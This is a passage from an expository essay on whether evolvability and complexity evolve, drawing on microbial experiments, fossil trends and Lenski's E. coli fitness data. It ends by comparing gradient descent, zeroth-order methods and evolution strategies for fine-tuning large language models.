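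This is good evidence that a lineage can win because of its potential for further adaptation. However, the winners had only kept their ancestor's ability to adapt, by avoiding a mutation that reduced it, and had not evolved any special ability of their own. The researchers also chose this population knowing that the less fit lineage had won, so the result does not show how often this happens.

### How far ahead selection can act

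Woods's result also answers Lynch's objection, because the lineages competed as individuals within one population. Draghi and Wagner cite a 1981 calculation by Günter Wagner that makes the same point. Suppose two types of asexual organism make up shares *p* and 1 − *p* of a population and have average fitnesses *m*₁ and *m*₂, measured as growth rates. The share of the first type then changes at the rate

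d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

If the first type produces better mutations, *m*₁ rises faster than *m*₂ and can eventually overtake it. From then on, ordinary selection favours the more evolvable type.

A more evolvable type may die out before its evolvability becomes an advantage. Suppose two types begin in equal numbers, but the more evolvable one starts out growing 4 percent more slowly per generation and closes the gap at a steady pace over 400 generations. By then, the other type outnumbers it by about 3,000 to one. That leaves more than 30,000 of the evolvable type in a population of 100 million, but only about three in a population of 10,000, where drift will probably eliminate them.

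Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, calculated more generally when a variant with better prospects will spread. They modelled large asexual populations in which many helpful mutations compete at the same time. A lineage in such a population usually needs several more helpful mutations before it can take over, so a small difference in its prospects can matter several times. If a variant changes the rate of helpful mutations from *U* to *U*′, and its lineage needs *k* more of them to win, then

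chance of taking over, relative to a neutral variant ≈ (*U*′/*U*)^*k*

If *k* is 3, doubling the mutation rate makes the variant eight times as likely to take over, whereas it would only double the chance if helpful mutations spread one at a time.

Selection acts even more strongly on variants that make future mutations more beneficial. A moderate increase in those benefits can help a variant as much as an ordinary helpful mutation, whereas the mutation rate would have to rise by orders of magnitude to have the same effect. In a large population, such a variant can spread even if it initially reduces fitness by more than a typical helpful mutation increases it. This fits the result of Woods and colleagues, in which a few mutations with larger benefits made up for a large initial disadvantage.

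Yet selection in large populations can also favour dead ends. Ferrare and Good considered a variant that gives an immediate benefit but prevents all further improvement. Selection favours it if that benefit is more than about 40 percent of the fittest individuals' lead over the average. If that lead is 10 percent, a benefit of just over 4 percent is enough. A lineage's prospects over the next few mutations can therefore affect selection, but a dead end can spread through the population before its long-term disadvantage appears.

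### Competition between whole lineages

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested whether selection could improve evolvability if lineages that failed to adapt died out. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can evolve between two forms. One grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid and produces large amounts of cellulose, while the other produces none.

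Each of four experimental populations consisted of eight lineages in separate tubes. Every lineage repeatedly had to evolve from the mat-forming form to the other within six days, then back within three. After each switch, the researchers started the next tube from a single colony of the required form, so the next switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to switch, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

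Two of the four populations became mutators, with mutation rates throughout the genome about 300 and 350 times as high as before. In a third, every lineage died out at the 48th switch. The fourth evolved a very high mutation rate in a single gene, while its rate elsewhere stayed the same.

In that gene, the seven-letter DNA sequence GGTGCCC had become easy to duplicate or lose. The cell reads the gene three letters at a time, so an extra copy shifts the reading of everything after it and disables the gene. This turns on cellulose production, and losing the extra copy turns it off again. Adding two more copies also restores the gene, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences can slip out of alignment when the cell copies its DNA, so each extra copy makes further changes more likely. With five extra copies, the rate of these mutations was more than 10,000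 times the ancestor's.

Before selection favoured this switch, other mutations had repeatedly disabled and restored the same gene, each giving the cells the form they needed at the time. Several restored the gene's function by making it more active, until its activity was 30 times the original level. This higher activity made copying errors in the gene more common, which made the first duplication of the seven letters more likely. Cells that inherited the duplication were about five times as likely as others to survive the next switch in the required form. As changes in the number of copies became common, the share of lineages that died out at each of these switches fell from 26 to 10 percent.

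Barnett and colleagues then made the test harder. They started 32 lineages from a clone with one extra copy, used much smaller populations and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Every lineage that made its first switch by losing the extra copy failed to switch back and died out. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

The gene made it easier for the bacteria to return to earlier forms, which is a narrow kind of evolvability. But it may also have helped them find new improvements. When the bacteria lost the mat-forming form through a change in the number of copies, 21 percent of the switches came with additional mutations, compared with 6 percent of other switches. Some of these extra mutations raised fitness, and cells that switch early have more time to acquire and spread them.

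*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment shows that selection can produce evolvability, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in nature. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived and think disease-causing bacteria face the most similar conditions in nature. These bacteria repeatedly face an immune response that few cells survive, and many have similar repeated sequences in genes that affect how they interact with their hosts.

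### Can evolution learn from past environments?

Draghi and Wagner simulated evolution in a changing environment without removing unsuccessful lineages themselves. Each organism had two traits and two genes. Each gene was an arrow on a plane with one trait on each axis, and the phenotype was the sum of the two arrows. Most mutations changed an arrow's length, while rarer ones changed its direction.

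Changes in length can move the organism only along a single line if both arrows point the same way, but anywhere on the plane if the arrows are at right angles. Draghi and Wagner therefore measured evolvability by the angle between the arrows, from 0 to 90 degrees. They followed populations of 600 for a million generations and moved the optimum to a random place every 1,000 generations.

The average angle would be 45 degrees by chance, but when direction mutations were rare enough, it evolved to about 60 degrees, with or without recombination. This happened mainly because evolvable populations were harder to replace. A population with a wide angle soon approached each new optimum through changes in length, and a large change in direction would then have done harm. A population with a narrow angle often remained far from the optimum, where such a change could help. Populations therefore went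 on changing direction until they had a wide angle, which they then tended to keep.

In this model, recombination does not remove the advantage of evolvability, because a change in length helps only if the arrow points in a suitable direction, so selection favours offspring that inherit both the change and the direction. This partly answers Sniegowski and Murphy, but real genomes are much more complicated, and greater evolvability had no apparent disadvantage in the model. The angle did not evolve when the optimum never moved.

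Changing environments can also leave a kind of memory in the interactions between genes. In 2016 Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolving systems of this kind resemble learning systems in a precise mathematical sense. For example, suppose

activity of gene 1 = *a* + *b* × activity of gene 2

where +1 means fully on and −1 fully off. If the environment favours having both genes on or both off, and gene 1 has not yet reached its best level, an increase in *b* helps. If it favours one on and the other off, a decrease in *b* helps. Selection therefore strengthens the connection when the genes need to be in the same state and weakens it when they need to be in opposite states. Hebb's rule, a classic model of learning, changes the connections between nerve cells in the same way.

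After many environments, *b* is large if the two genes usually had to change together. A mutation that turns on gene 2 then also turns on gene 1, so mutations tend to produce combinations that worked before. *Evolution of Evolvability in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports an example in simulated networks, where each change of environment required nine genes to switch on or off. At first the populations adapted slowly and failed to reach the target, but later the best individuals switched eight of the nine genes almost immediately through mutation.

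A learning system is most useful if it can also handle new cases. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found this ability in simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules that evolved under goals made from different combinations of the same sub-goals. They adapted rapidly to new combinations as well as to those they had evolved under.

The comparison with learning explains how selection can appear to anticipate the future, provided that the future resembles the past. It also suggests when this will fail. Unlike a learning program, which can return to old examples, a population meets one environment at a time and may lose what it gained in earlier ones. In Kashtan and Alon's simulations of modularity, modules soon disappeared when the goal stopped changing. This apparent foresight can also fail when environments change too fast. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability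 when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024), a study of self-copying computer programs, found this limit, according to Live Science's *Evolution itself can evolve, new study argues*.

Kumawat and colleagues found that their programs became more evolvable in two ways. Some evolved genomes in which mutations readily produced adaptations to environments they had met before. Programs also evolved higher mutation rates, which helped them adapt to entirely new environments. Barnett's bacteria likewise evolved either a switch in one gene or a higher mutation rate throughout the genome, though their task only required adapting to environments they had met before.

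### Large animals

The conditions that favour evolvability in these experiments are much less common in large animals. Mammals and birds reproduce sexually, so a variant stays with the mutations it produces only if they are close by on the same chromosome. In humans, recombination separates two neighbouring DNA letters about once in 100 million generations. If a mutation takes 1,000 generations to spread, the stretch that stays together is about 100,000 letters long, which is a thirty-thousandth of the genome and contains less than one gene on average. A variant could still benefit from mutations elsewhere if they worked only in combination with it, as in Draghi and Wagner's model.

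Large animals also have smaller populations. In many of Ferrare and Good's simulations, one birth in 100,000 has a new helpful mutation, so a population of 100 million gets 1,000 every generation. At the same rate, a mammal with an effective population size of 10,000 would get one every ten generations, and most of those would disappear by chance. Competition between helpful mutations, which makes a lineage's prospects important in the model, would be much weaker. Cancer may be the best place to look for selection for evolvability in a large animal, because tumour cells reproduce asexually and can form very large populations.

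Animals do meet recurring environments, such as ice ages and returning parasites, and past environments could have shaped how their genes interact. But competition between species is slow. Suppose a variant makes a species more evolvable but lowers each carrier's fitness by 0.1 percent. Selection within the species would reduce it from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent in about 9,000 generations, which is less than 50,000 years at five years per generation. Mammal species typically last about a million years. Competition between species is therefore unlikely to preserve such a variant unless it reduces fitness only very slightly.

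Sexual reproduction may be an exception. Some species of lizards and fish consist entirely of females, which pass on their genes without mixing them with a male's. They should multiply faster than sexual species because they produce no males. Yet most of these lineages are recent offshoots of sexual species, which suggests that they tend to die out early. They may die out because they adapt too slowly, in which case competition between lineages has helped preserve an ability to evolve. But they may also die out because they accumulate harmful mutations, in which case sex survives because it protects adaptations that a species already has.

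## Has life grown more complex, and has adaptation slowed?

Life began as single cells and now includes trees and whales, so the maximum complexity of organisms has clearly risen. But most organisms alive today are still bacteria. A few lineages can raise the maximum even if most gain no complexity. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, therefore looked for trends in the maximum and the average separately. He defined complexity as the number of different kinds of parts or interactions, whether or not they are useful, so biologists can use his definition without assuming in advance that complex organisms are harder or easier to improve.

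### Passive and driven trends

Average complexity can rise even if each lineage is as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. In a simple model, 1,000 lineages start at the minimum possible complexity. At each step, each lineage moves up or down by one unit with equal probability, except that a lineage at the minimum can only move up. After 100 steps, the average is about 8 units above the minimum and the most complex lineage is about 34 above it. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 80 and the most complex lineage is at about 340, but values near the minimum are still the most common.

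McShea calls this a passive trend. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared it to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter. In a driven trend, by contrast, increases outnumber decreases throughout the group, for example because selection favours extra parts.

Maximum complexity could rise even if complexity were a modest handicap. If decreases in complexity were somewhat more common than increases, most lineages would stay simple, but as the number of lineages grew, a few would still become complex. The existence of complex animals therefore doesn't show that complexity isn't a handicap.

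One test for a driven trend is whether the simplest members of a growing group also become more complex. A passive trend should leave some lineages near the minimum complexity, but a weakly driven one can too. A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants in lineages far enough above the minimum that it doesn't affect them. If the trend is passive, increases and decreases in complexity should be about equally common in these lineages.

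McShea reviewed studies of several animal groups, including these:

| Group | Measure of complexity | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Aquatic arthropods | Kinds of leg | Average and maximum rose, then levelled off |
| Vertebrates | Differences among vertebrae | Maximum rose, and almost certainly the average |
| Ammonoids (extinct shelled relatives of squid) | Folding of the seams in the shell | Average rose, then fell slightly |
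| Corals | Share of genera that form colonies | Average fell |

The trend in vertebrates looks passive, because the simplest backbones stayed about as uniform as those of fish, and descendants did not tend to have more differentiated backbones than their ancestors. In arthropods, the minimum complexity rose for a time, which suggests a driven trend.

Cell types were the only parts that researchers had counted across all animals. Traditional counts run from roughly ten in sponges to about 200 in humans. In 1993 James Valentine and colleagues plotted these counts against the age of each body plan and found that the maximum had risen over time. McShea pointed out that biologists have studied vertebrate tissues most closely and so have probably noticed finer distinctions there. The counts also come from living species, so they miss any extinct relatives that had more cell types. He thought the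 same data could fit a rapid early rise with little change afterwards.

McShea concluded in 1996 that the evidence was too weak to accept or reject a general trend in complexity. Researchers had studied few groups, and most were ones where they could have predicted a trend before measuring it.

### Two jumps in body size

Fossils preserve body size better than they preserve cell types. In *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (2009), Payne, Boyer and colleagues compiled the sizes of the largest known fossils from each period. Maximum volume grew by about 16 orders of magnitude, and three-quarters of that growth came in two jumps. The first, about 1.9 billion years ago, coincided with the first visible fossils of organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The second, between 600 and 450 million years ago, took place among multicellular organisms. Between the jumps,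 maximum size stayed about the same for a billion years.

A simple passive trend would not produce this pattern. If sizes changed at random and the number of species stayed constant, the maximum size (on a logarithmic scale) would grow with the square root of time. Half the increase would then have come in the first quarter of life's history, before the first jump.

The date of that jump is uncertain because some palaeontologists interpret the key fossils as strands of microbes. Without those fossils as evidence, the jump could have happened as late as 1.6 billion years ago.

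Payne and colleagues argue that each jump required a more complex kind of organism, but that complexity alone was not enough. The oldest definite fossil of a multicellular organism with nucleated cells, a red alga, is about 600 million years older than the start of the second jump. Both jumps roughly coincided with rises in atmospheric oxygen, which large bodies need. The largest animals have grown only about thirtyfold since the second jump. This suggests that they are near a limit on size, though that would not necessarily limit their fitness.

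Average size also rose among marine animals. Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals*, compiled the sizes of 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. (Cope's rule is the claim that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies.) The average volume grew by a factor of 150 and the maximum by more than 100,000, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten. Random drift from a small starting size could not explain these changes. The average rose mostly because some classes diversified more than others, not because of widespread selection for larger size within populations.

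The averages are uncertain at the lower end because the data lack many of the tiniest animals, according to *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*. In bryozoans, which are small colonial animals, the pattern is almost the reverse. Liow and Taylor (2019), in *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, found that younger species often had larger individuals than older species of the same genus, but individual size showed no overall trend over 150 million years. A trend within lineages therefore doesn't imply one in the whole group, or vice versa.

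### Gains and losses of parts

Size is a poor measure of complexity among animals with similar bodies, since a whale has much the same kinds of parts as a mouse. Variety among limbs is a better measure for crustaceans. A crustacean whose legs are all alike is simpler, in McShea's sense, than a lobster, which has different limbs for sensing, feeding, walking and swimming.

Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much an animal's limbs differed from one another in 66 major groups of living and fossil crustaceans. When they paired 12 extinct groups from more than 250 million years ago with living relatives, the living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, ten or more increases would occur only about 2 percent of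 the time. Newly appearing groups also tended to have more kinds of limbs than the average at the time, while those that died out had more limbs of the same kind.

This is much better evidence for a driven trend than a rising maximum would be, because the increase happened separately in most of the lineages. Adamowicz and colleagues call the trend "probably driven". The evidence does not show whether selection favoured specialised limbs or some other bias produced them, and it covers only one part of the body in one group.

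Other lineages have become simpler. Parasites often lose parts they no longer need. Myxozoans, which parasitize fish and worms, descend from relatives of jellyfish, but many have bodies of only a few cells. Vertebrate skulls have tended to lose bones. *From More to Fewer* (Adamowicz and Purvis, 2006) describes a supposedly widespread tendency for repeated parts, such as segments, to evolve mainly by loss and fusion. A lineage that loses segments can still gain kinds of segment, so its complexity may fall on one measure and rise on another.

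### Do parts diversify without selection?

In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that complexity tends to increase even without selection. Parts that start out alike accumulate different random changes, so they become less alike, as identical fence posts do when they weather. McShea and Brandon accept that selection or constraints on development can prevent the increase.

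Suppose an animal has two legs of equal length, and random mutations lengthen or shorten each one by a millimetre per step. At first, the difference in length can only grow or stay at zero. Once the legs differ by ten millimetres, the next step is as likely to reduce the difference as to increase it. If complexity is the difference in length, this is a passive trend away from a lower bound. But if complexity is the square of that difference, its expected value rises by two square millimetres at every step, however much the legs already differ. The strength of the law therefore depends partly on the measure of differentiation.

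The tendency is stronger when parts can differ in many traits. As in Fisher's model, most random changes are then sideways, and so move a part further from its counterpart.

In 2012 Martin Barrett, Elliott Sober and colleagues objected that mutation and drift are causes of evolution. In their view, a population on which no evolutionary causes act should not change, so increasing complexity is not its natural state. Another difficulty is that random mutations often destroy parts. Cave fish lose their eyes when they no longer need them, which leaves them with fewer kinds of parts. Supporters can reply that eyes take energy to maintain, so selection may favour their loss.

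Leonore Fleming and McShea tested the law in 2013 by comparing mutant laboratory fruit flies with normal ones, and found that the mutants were more complex. The result is suggestive, but the sample may be biased, because geneticists tend to keep mutants that look unusual, and a fly with one odd part counts as more complex. The experiment also provides little evidence about how many such changes would survive in nature.

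### Sixty thousand generations of *E. coli*

Fossils show changes in form, but they don't show how quickly organisms became fitter. Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* does, because his group measures the bacteria's fitness against that of their revived ancestors. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of these measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the equations, where *w* is the growth rate relative to the ancestor's and *t* is the number of generations:

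Curve with a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007 *t* / (*t* + 4,431)

Power law: *w* = (0.00515 *t* + 1)^0.095

The first curve can never rise above 1.70, while the power law has no upper limit. They are nevertheless hard to tell apart at first:

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

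The power law fitted better than the curve with a ceiling. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling underestimated it.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from nine of the 12 populations, leaving out three that the standard test could not measure reliably. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 percent on average. The curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3 percent and the power law 3.9 percent.

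These results weigh against Kvitek and Sherlock's suggestion that adaptation slows because bacteria approach a maximum fitness for their environment. They can't rule out a much higher maximum, which would have little effect on the first 60,000 generations. Shorter experiments are even less informative. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* reports that a power law was the most probable model for yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations, but none of the alternative models could be rejected from the data.

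### Why the gains shrink

According to the fitted power law, the bacteria took about 200 generations to gain their first 7 percent of fitness. Starting from generation 50,000, another 7 percent would take about 50,000 generations. Each 7 percent gain roughly halves the speed of further improvement.

One reason is that helpful mutations tend to give smaller advantages to bacteria that are already fitter, which biologists call diminishing-returns epistasis. Another is that lineages with different helpful mutations compete, and most of those mutations disappear when another lineage wins. A mutation with a smaller advantage also takes longer to spread. Wiser and colleagues showed that a model with diminishing returns and competition between lineages produces a power law.

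The bacteria's adaptation slowed even though they didn't become notably more complex. They are still single cells, and some of their helpful mutations worked by disabling genes, though one of the 12 populations gained the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that the others can't use. Growing complexity therefore isn't needed to explain why improvements become harder to find. But because all the populations started from the same kind of cell, the experiment can't show whether gains would shrink more slowly in a simpler organism.

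Evolvability also differed among populations of similar complexity. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the population Ara+1 improved by 2.5 percent, while the fastest improved by 7.6 percent. Ara+1 was already the least fit of the nine populations, so if diminishing returns were the only factor, it should have gained more. It had acquired many mutations from a piece of DNA that copies itself into new places and often disrupts genes. Lenski and colleagues suggest that this left fewer opportunities for small refinements, but they call the idea a conjecture.

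### Adaptive changes in animal proteins

Researchers can't run such an experiment on whales, but they can estimate how many of the changes in a species' proteins were adaptive. A helpful mutation usually spreads so quickly that it rarely shows up as variation within a species, but it remains as a difference between species. Geneticists therefore use variation within a species to predict how many protein differences from a related species would have accumulated without helpful mutations. As a baseline, they use silent mutations, which change the DNA but not the protein. They attribute any protein differences beyond the predicted number to adaptation.

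Galtier (2016), in *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis*, applied this method to 44 pairs of animal species. The estimated share of protein changes that were adaptive ranged from 18 to 93 percent and exceeded half in most species. It was low in primates but did not differ significantly between vertebrates and invertebrates. If vertebrates are more complex, these data show no sign that complexity reduces the adaptive share.

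The share is not consistently high in single-celled organisms either. Earlier studies that Galtier cites estimated it to be near zero in yeast but above half in gut bacteria.

The share can also be misleading, because it depends on how many non-adaptive changes a species accumulates. Suppose two species each have 5 adaptive protein changes for every 100 silent ones, after correcting for how often each kind of mutation arises. If one has 5 non-adaptive protein changes on the same scale and the other has 15, their adaptive shares are 50 and 25 percent, even though both accumulate adaptive changes equally fast.

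Galtier found a similar pattern in the real data. Species with larger effective populations had a larger share of adaptive changes, but mainly because selection removed more of their slightly harmful mutations. Their rate of adaptive change was no higher, and among the 26 species with the largest samples, it was lower in larger populations. Galtier suggests that small populations accumulate slightly harmful changes and so have more opportunities for helpful ones that compensate. If so, many of their adaptive changes only restore lost fitness.

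The estimates also depend on a species' history. If a population was once small, it may have accumulated harmful changes that now look adaptive. *Changing Population Size in McDonald–Kreitman Style Analyses* notes that changes in population size bias these methods, and that human and chimpanzee populations seem to have shrunk substantially since the two species separated. *Detecting positive selection in the genome* adds that selection on supposedly neutral silent mutations can inflate the estimated share of adaptive changes, especially in large populations. Galtier got different results for the same pair of species depending on which species' variation he used.

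### Population size and generation time

Complex animals are often large, and large animals usually have smaller populations and longer generations. Both differences could slow their adaptation even if complexity itself did not. Suppose a small invertebrate has an effective population of a million and ten generations a year, while a mammal has an effective population of 10,000 and one generation every ten years. With the same mutation rate per generation, the invertebrate population gets 10,000 times as many new mutations each year. In Orr's model, by comparison, increasing the number of traits from 4 to 100 slowed adaptation by a factor of 51. Large animals have higher mutation rates per generation, but this would make up only part of the difference.

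Galtier's rates measure adaptive changes relative to silent ones, which also accumulate more slowly per year when generations are long. This largely removes the effect of generation time, but it also means the rates can't show which species adapts faster per year. Lenski's bacteria completed 60,000 generations in about 25 years, whereas humans would need about 1.5 million years.

Even a perfect count of adaptive changes would not measure how much fitness a species gained. In 2013 João Lourenço, Sylvain Glémin and Galtier simulated Fisher's model in a changing environment and found that the number of traits affected the rate of adaptive changes more than population size did. Organisms with more traits can go through more adaptive changes because each change brings less progress. In the earlier example of Orr's model, an organism with 100 traits would initially need more than five adaptive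 changes to make the progress that one with 4 traits makes in a single change. Its proteins could therefore show more adaptive changes while its fitness rose more slowly.

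## Does gradient-based training avoid the cost of random mutation?

In Orr's version of Fisher's model, organisms with many traits adapt slowly because most random mutations are nearly perpendicular to the direction of improvement. A large language model, an AI system that learns to predict and write text, has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Orr's result suggests that engineers would make almost no progress if they relied on random mutation to improve it. Instead, they calculate which way to change each parameter.

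### Calculating the slope

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a network does on a set of examples. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at once, each in proportion to its slope and in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

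If engineers measured the slopes one at a time, a billion parameters would take a billion extra runs of the network. Backpropagation avoids this by treating the network as a chain of simple operations. The computer stores the result of each operation, then works backwards from the loss, multiplying slopes. If the loss rises by 3 for every unit of some layer's output, and that output rises by 2 for every unit of a parameter, the parameter's slope is 3 × 2 = 6. The computer reuses the slopes it calculates for later operations to find the slopes of all the earlier parameters. *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) states that the whole gradient takes at most five times as much extra computation as evaluating the function once.

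Backpropagation needs a lot of memory to store intermediate results. In tests by Malladi, Gao and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, 2023), training took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model.

### Blind and directed steps

Computer scientists compare search methods on a bowl, which is Fisher's single peak turned upside down. The simplest random method makes one randomly changed copy of the current solution and keeps the better of the two. For a round bowl with a large number of dimensions, *n*, *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) gives this method's best average progress as 0.2025/*n* of the remaining distance per trial. With the best step size, the copy is better 27 percent of the time. At that average rate of progress, halving the distance to the optimum takes about 3.4*n* trials, or 3.4 billion for a billion parameters.

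Gradient descent can reach the bottom of a round bowl in one step, because the gradient points straight along the line to it. On a stretched bowl, it has to take steps short enough for the steepest direction, so it moves slowly along the flattest one. If *λ*_max and *λ*_min are the curvatures in those two directions, halving the distance takes at most about

0.69 × *λ*_max / *λ*_min steps

When the most sharply curved direction is 100 times as curved as the flattest, this takes 69 steps, whether the network has ten parameters or a billion.

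The random method's 1/*n* scaling comes from the same geometry as Orr's cost of complexity. With mutations of the best size, adaptation in Orr's populations slows even more, as 1/*n*², because most helpful mutations disappear by chance, whereas a computer can keep every improvement it finds.

The number of parameters matters less on a stretched bowl. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) derives bounds in which the random method's progress per trial is proportional to *λ*_min divided by the sum of all the curvatures. Compared with gradient descent, it therefore needs more steps by a factor of roughly

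(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ) / *λ*_max

On a round bowl this factor is *n*. But suppose that, of a billion directions, 100 have a curvature of 1 and the rest have a curvature of one ten-millionth. The curvatures then add up to about 200, so random search is only about 200 times slower.

### Slopes from random perturbations

A search that throws away every failed trial wastes information. If a small random change raises the loss, the opposite change will usually lower it. Some methods therefore run the network twice, once with its parameters *θ* shifted a small distance *ε* along a random direction *z* and once with the opposite shift. The slope along *z* is approximately

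[loss(*θ* + *εz*) − loss(*θ* − *εz*)] / 2*ε*

The computer then moves the parameters along *z* by an amount proportional to this slope, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

In the worst case, gradient-free methods still slow down in proportion to the number of dimensions, *n*. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved that these methods usually need at most *n* times as many steps as gradient methods. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, found that the error after a given number of steps is √*n* times as large. Because the error in their setting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, making up the difference takes *n* times as many steps. They also proved that no method that measures only function values can do much better in the worst case.

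Language models turned out to be much easier to fine-tune this way than the worst case. In 2023 Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which uses the two-run estimate for fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further on a particular task. They compared 20,000 steps of MeZO with 625 steps of backpropagation on a model with 13 billion parameters. MeZO came within 1 percentage point of backpropagation, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 32 times as many steps, whereas the worst-case theory allows for 13 billion times as many.

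### A population of 30

Evolution strategies use a population of random changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters this way. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added a different random change to each, and scored the copies on a task. They then shifted the original model by a weighted average of the 30 changes. The weights were positive for copies that scored above average and negative for those that scored below it. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters.

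The main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy for the best-known 7-billion-parameter model in the study rose from 31 to 67 percent, compared with at most 55 percent with reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on scores instead of correct answers.

Evolution strategies have not consistently outperformed reinforcement learning. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared them with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. On Countdown, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 56 percent and evolution strategies scored 53 percent. Qiu and colleagues had reported 15 percent for GRPO and 37 percent for evolution strategies with the same model, so Qiu's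 version of GRPO may have been poorly tuned. In both studies, a population of 30 was enough to improve a model with over a billion parameters.

The gradient method in this comparison, GRPO, is noisy. A right-or-wrong score has no slope to calculate, so GRPO has to estimate the gradient from a sample of answers. When correct text is available, as in the initial training of a language model (pretraining), backpropagation gets much more information from each run. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining by random perturbation needs large populations.

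### Progress when every copy is worse

Natural selection needs some mutants that are fitter than their parent. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that evolution strategies can improve a model without any such mutants. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and scored the parent along with its 30 altered copies. Partway through training, every copy scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

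The explanation is that random changes to billions of parameters all have almost exactly the same length, so the curvature of the landscape lowers every copy's score by nearly the same amount. The copies' scores then differ mainly because some copies moved slightly uphill and others slightly downhill. Suppose the parent scores 80 and the copies score between 60 and 64. The copies at 64 still show which direction is uphill, and a much shorter step in that direction can bring the parent above 80.

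Smaller changes produced some copies that scored higher than the parent, but the model improved much less because noise obscured small differences in score. Dailey and colleagues also tried applying only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to a short step. This improved the model, but less than the weighted average did.

They derived an approximate formula for the expected gain in each round:

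expected gain ≈ *αG* − *α*²*C* / 2*N*

Here *α* is the step size, *N* is the population size and *C* is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. *G* depends on how steep the landscape is and how clearly the slope shows in the scores. A larger population reduces the second term, the harm from sideways movement, but doesn't increase the first. Beyond a certain population size, there is little harm left to remove. In the Sudoku experiment, the gain levelled off at a population of about 30.

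By the paper's calculation, the 7-billion-parameter model still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful progress. It can improve only because the loss barely changes along almost all of those directions.

### How many dimensions matter?

A population of 30 is probably enough because fine-tuning has a low effective dimension. Dailey and colleagues calculate this dimension from the curvatures, using the same formula that biologists use for organisms. If every added parameter contributed as much curvature as the last, *C* would grow with the size of the model, and so would the required population.

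In an earlier paper, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that engineers could fine-tune a pretrained language model about as well by adjusting a small set of numbers that together control all its parameters as by adjusting each parameter separately. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that this line of work also found that larger models need fewer of these numbers. If each added parameter made a model harder to adjust, we would expect larger models to need more.

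Liang and colleagues found that populations of about the same size could still find improvements as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But they did not measure the full set of curvatures, so the evidence for a low effective dimension is indirect. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested it in another way. If nearly every direction is flat, a model trained by evolution strategies should drift like a random walk, and the distance from its starting point should be

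distance ≈ *α* √(*Td* / *N*)

where *T* is the number of rounds and *d* the number of parameters. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds, and they measured 87.3. The model had drifted much as a population drifts along a neutral network, while its score on Countdown rose from about 20 to 75 percent.

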